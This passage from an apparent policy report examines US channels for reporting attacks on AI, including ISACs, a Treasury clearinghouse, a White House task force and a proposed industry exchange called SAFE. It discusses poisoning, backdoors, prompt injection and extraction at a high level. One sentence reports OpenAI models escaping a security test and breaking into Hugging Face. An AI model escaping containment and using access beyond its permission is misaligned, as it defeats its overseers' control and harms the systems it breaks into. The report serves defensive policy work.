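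IT-ISAC, the existing centre for technology companies, opposes a new body. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that the government can already share intelligence on AI threats through channels that IT-ISAC's members trust. IT-ISAC has special forums for the subject and exchanges reports with the centres for other industries. Those centres know their members' equipment and can adapt warnings to it, which is useful because a hospital and a power company may need different advice about the same attack.

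IT-ISAC compares AI to phishing and customised malware, which have no information-sharing centres of their own, and calls it "just one of many tools in an attacker's arsenal". The comparison works for attacks that use AI but not for attacks on AI. A bank that receives a phishing email needs much the same warning whether a person or a model wrote it. When a dataset is poisoned or a model is stolen, the useful evidence is in training records that most ISAC members have never had to examine. IT-ISAC could still handle reports of these attacks if enough model developers joined and it hired people who understand them. That might be quicker than waiting for a separate AI centre, which had no launch date after six months.

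Another objection is that the new centre might leave out frontier developers. The Action Plan says the centre would share AI-security intelligence "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors". Frontier developers are not one of those sectors, so on a narrow reading the plan would connect the users of AI but exclude the companies with the training data and query logs. Banerjee and Aarne's version is built around the developers. Cybersecurity Dive also expects AI companies to take part and to brief the government on flaws in models, so the wording may be narrower than the intention. The coding company in the example would need to know who could join before it could rely on the centre.

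Another proposal, made in July in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026), is for a fusion centre, an office where analysts from different organisations combine their information. The proposal followed Anthropic's decision to delay the release of a model, Mythos 5, because of its hacking ability. That concern is about attacks made with AI, but a centre that included developers could also examine attacks on their models.

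### The clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The White House announced it in mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline. The clearinghouse brings together AI developers and providers of essential services such as banks, hospitals and energy companies. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that developers of open-source models are taking part, but that the White House's cyber director did not name them.

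The clearinghouse exists because advanced models can find large numbers of software flaws. If five companies run models over the same banking software, they may all report the same flaw, and its maintainers must then read five reports before starting on a patch. The order, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the clearinghouse to coordinate these searches, confirm what they find, and decide which patches to produce and distribute first.

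All of this work concerns "software vulnerabilities", and the order does not mention poisoned data, jailbreaks or model extraction in connection with the clearinghouse. How well an attack on AI fits therefore depends on whether there is a flaw that someone can confirm and patch:

- A flaw in Langflow, Ray or other software around a model fits easily.
- A prompt-injection flaw in a specific product, such as the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, probably fits, because the vendor can change the product.
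- A backdoored model file is doubtful. Users can delete or replace it, but scanning for software flaws would not find the backdoor.
- Poisoned files on a public site do not fit, because no program has to contain a mistake.
- Extraction through ordinary queries does not fit either.

One general aim of Trump's order is to protect American intellectual property from theft, which could cover a copied model. But the section on the clearinghouse gives the clearinghouse no task that would help in such a case. The coding company could report a weakness in its download software to the clearinghouse, but would have to report the 300 files, the prompt and the suspicious accounts elsewhere.

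Participation is voluntary, and the order creates no new protection from lawsuits. The Act's definition of an indicator is less of a problem here because it covers descriptions of software vulnerabilities.

### The White House task force

Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks on 4 October 2026 and named it the "Super Intelligence Force". *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. At its first meeting, the members created three subcommittees, which cover work with infrastructure operators, incident reporting and response, and law enforcement.

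The reporting subcommittee could eventually matter a great deal to the coding company. On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the members adopted no rules or new legal protections.

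The discussion about infrastructure operators concerned attacks carried out with AI, so a bank whose fraud model had been poisoned might not think it was being asked to report. The standards for developers are more promising for reporting attacks on models, but much depends on what counts as a safety incident. A developer that found and removed 300 poisoned files before training might conclude that it had no incident to report.

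CISA's absence from the public discussion of the task force has drawn criticism. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' warnings that the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency already advises those operators and wrote the only government playbook for reporting attacks on AI. Its absence from announcements does not prove that the White House has excluded it, and its staff may be helping in private.

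There is also a legal reason to involve CISA. The 2015 Act ties protection from lawsuits to the reporting process that CISA runs, so a separate task-force mailbox might offer companies less protection than CISA's existing web form. The White House could avoid this by sending all reports through CISA and letting the subcommittee read them. This would take little effort and spare companies from guessing which office to tell first.

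### The Government Accountability Office on data sharing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published its assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* in November 2026. Several experts it consulted named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as major difficulties. Better sharing of threat information is one of the assessment's 16 options for policymakers.

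This only indirectly supports a channel devoted to attacks on AI. GAO's four research questions cover how AI helps attackers, how it helps defenders, what difficulties defenders have with it and what policymakers could do, but not attacks on models. "Data sharing" came up in the context of defenders' difficulties using AI tools, where it could cover more than incident reports.

The two incidents in GAO's summary also involve attackers using AI rather than attacking it. In one, someone used several AI agents to test malware against security products. In the other, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords. The summary's closest mention of attacks on AI is that generative AI brings new risks and can enlarge the attack surface, the number of places where an attacker can try to get in. Some of the policy options would still help with such attacks, such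 as researching how to identify AI agents and checking the output of AI security tools before relying on them.

According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO's experts also wanted a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act, but GAO did not mention that the law had lapsed or was about to expire again.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Companies have meanwhile drafted their own confidential channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a security test and broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face helped to write the draft, as did Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

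SAFE would look for failures that recur at different companies and base its tests, detection rules and advice on them. MITRE already runs a confidential scheme for AI incidents, but SAFE's draft contains firmer duties. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the following timetable:

| Time | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tell the affected organisations |
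| 72 hours | Tell customers if there is credible evidence that their data was exposed |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary account, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on repairs |

Members would also keep the prompts, records of the agent's actions and tool calls, and the permissions and credentials it had. For an attack on an agent, this evidence is often more useful than an address or a file hash because another company could use it to test whether its own agent can be made to take the same steps.

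Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer could not withhold a report on the grounds that its agent had believed it was in a simulation. The rule would also make it easier to report a suspicious dataset, because the company would not first have to prove that someone had poisoned it on purpose.

Some near misses would also be reportable. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster that these would be the most valuable reports, because breaches make news but an agent that tests a boundary and fails normally goes unmentioned. The coding company would have such a near miss if it found its 300 files before training on them. With its report, other developers could search for the phrase in time to remove it.

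The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and others report safety problems to NASA in confidence. Pilots have a strong reason to use that system because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly through it. SAFE lacks this incentive because a private exchange cannot waive government penalties. It could offer confidentiality by contract. The 2015 Act can also protect sharing between companies as well as with the government, but only while it is in force and only for information that meets its definition.

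SAFE is not yet operating. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents it as a request for comments. Even after it opens, reports to SAFE will not reach the government unless the two agree on a way to pass them along. For now, the coding company's most practical option is to report through CISA's web form, using the playbook to decide what to include and getting a lawyer's opinion on the jailbreak prompt.
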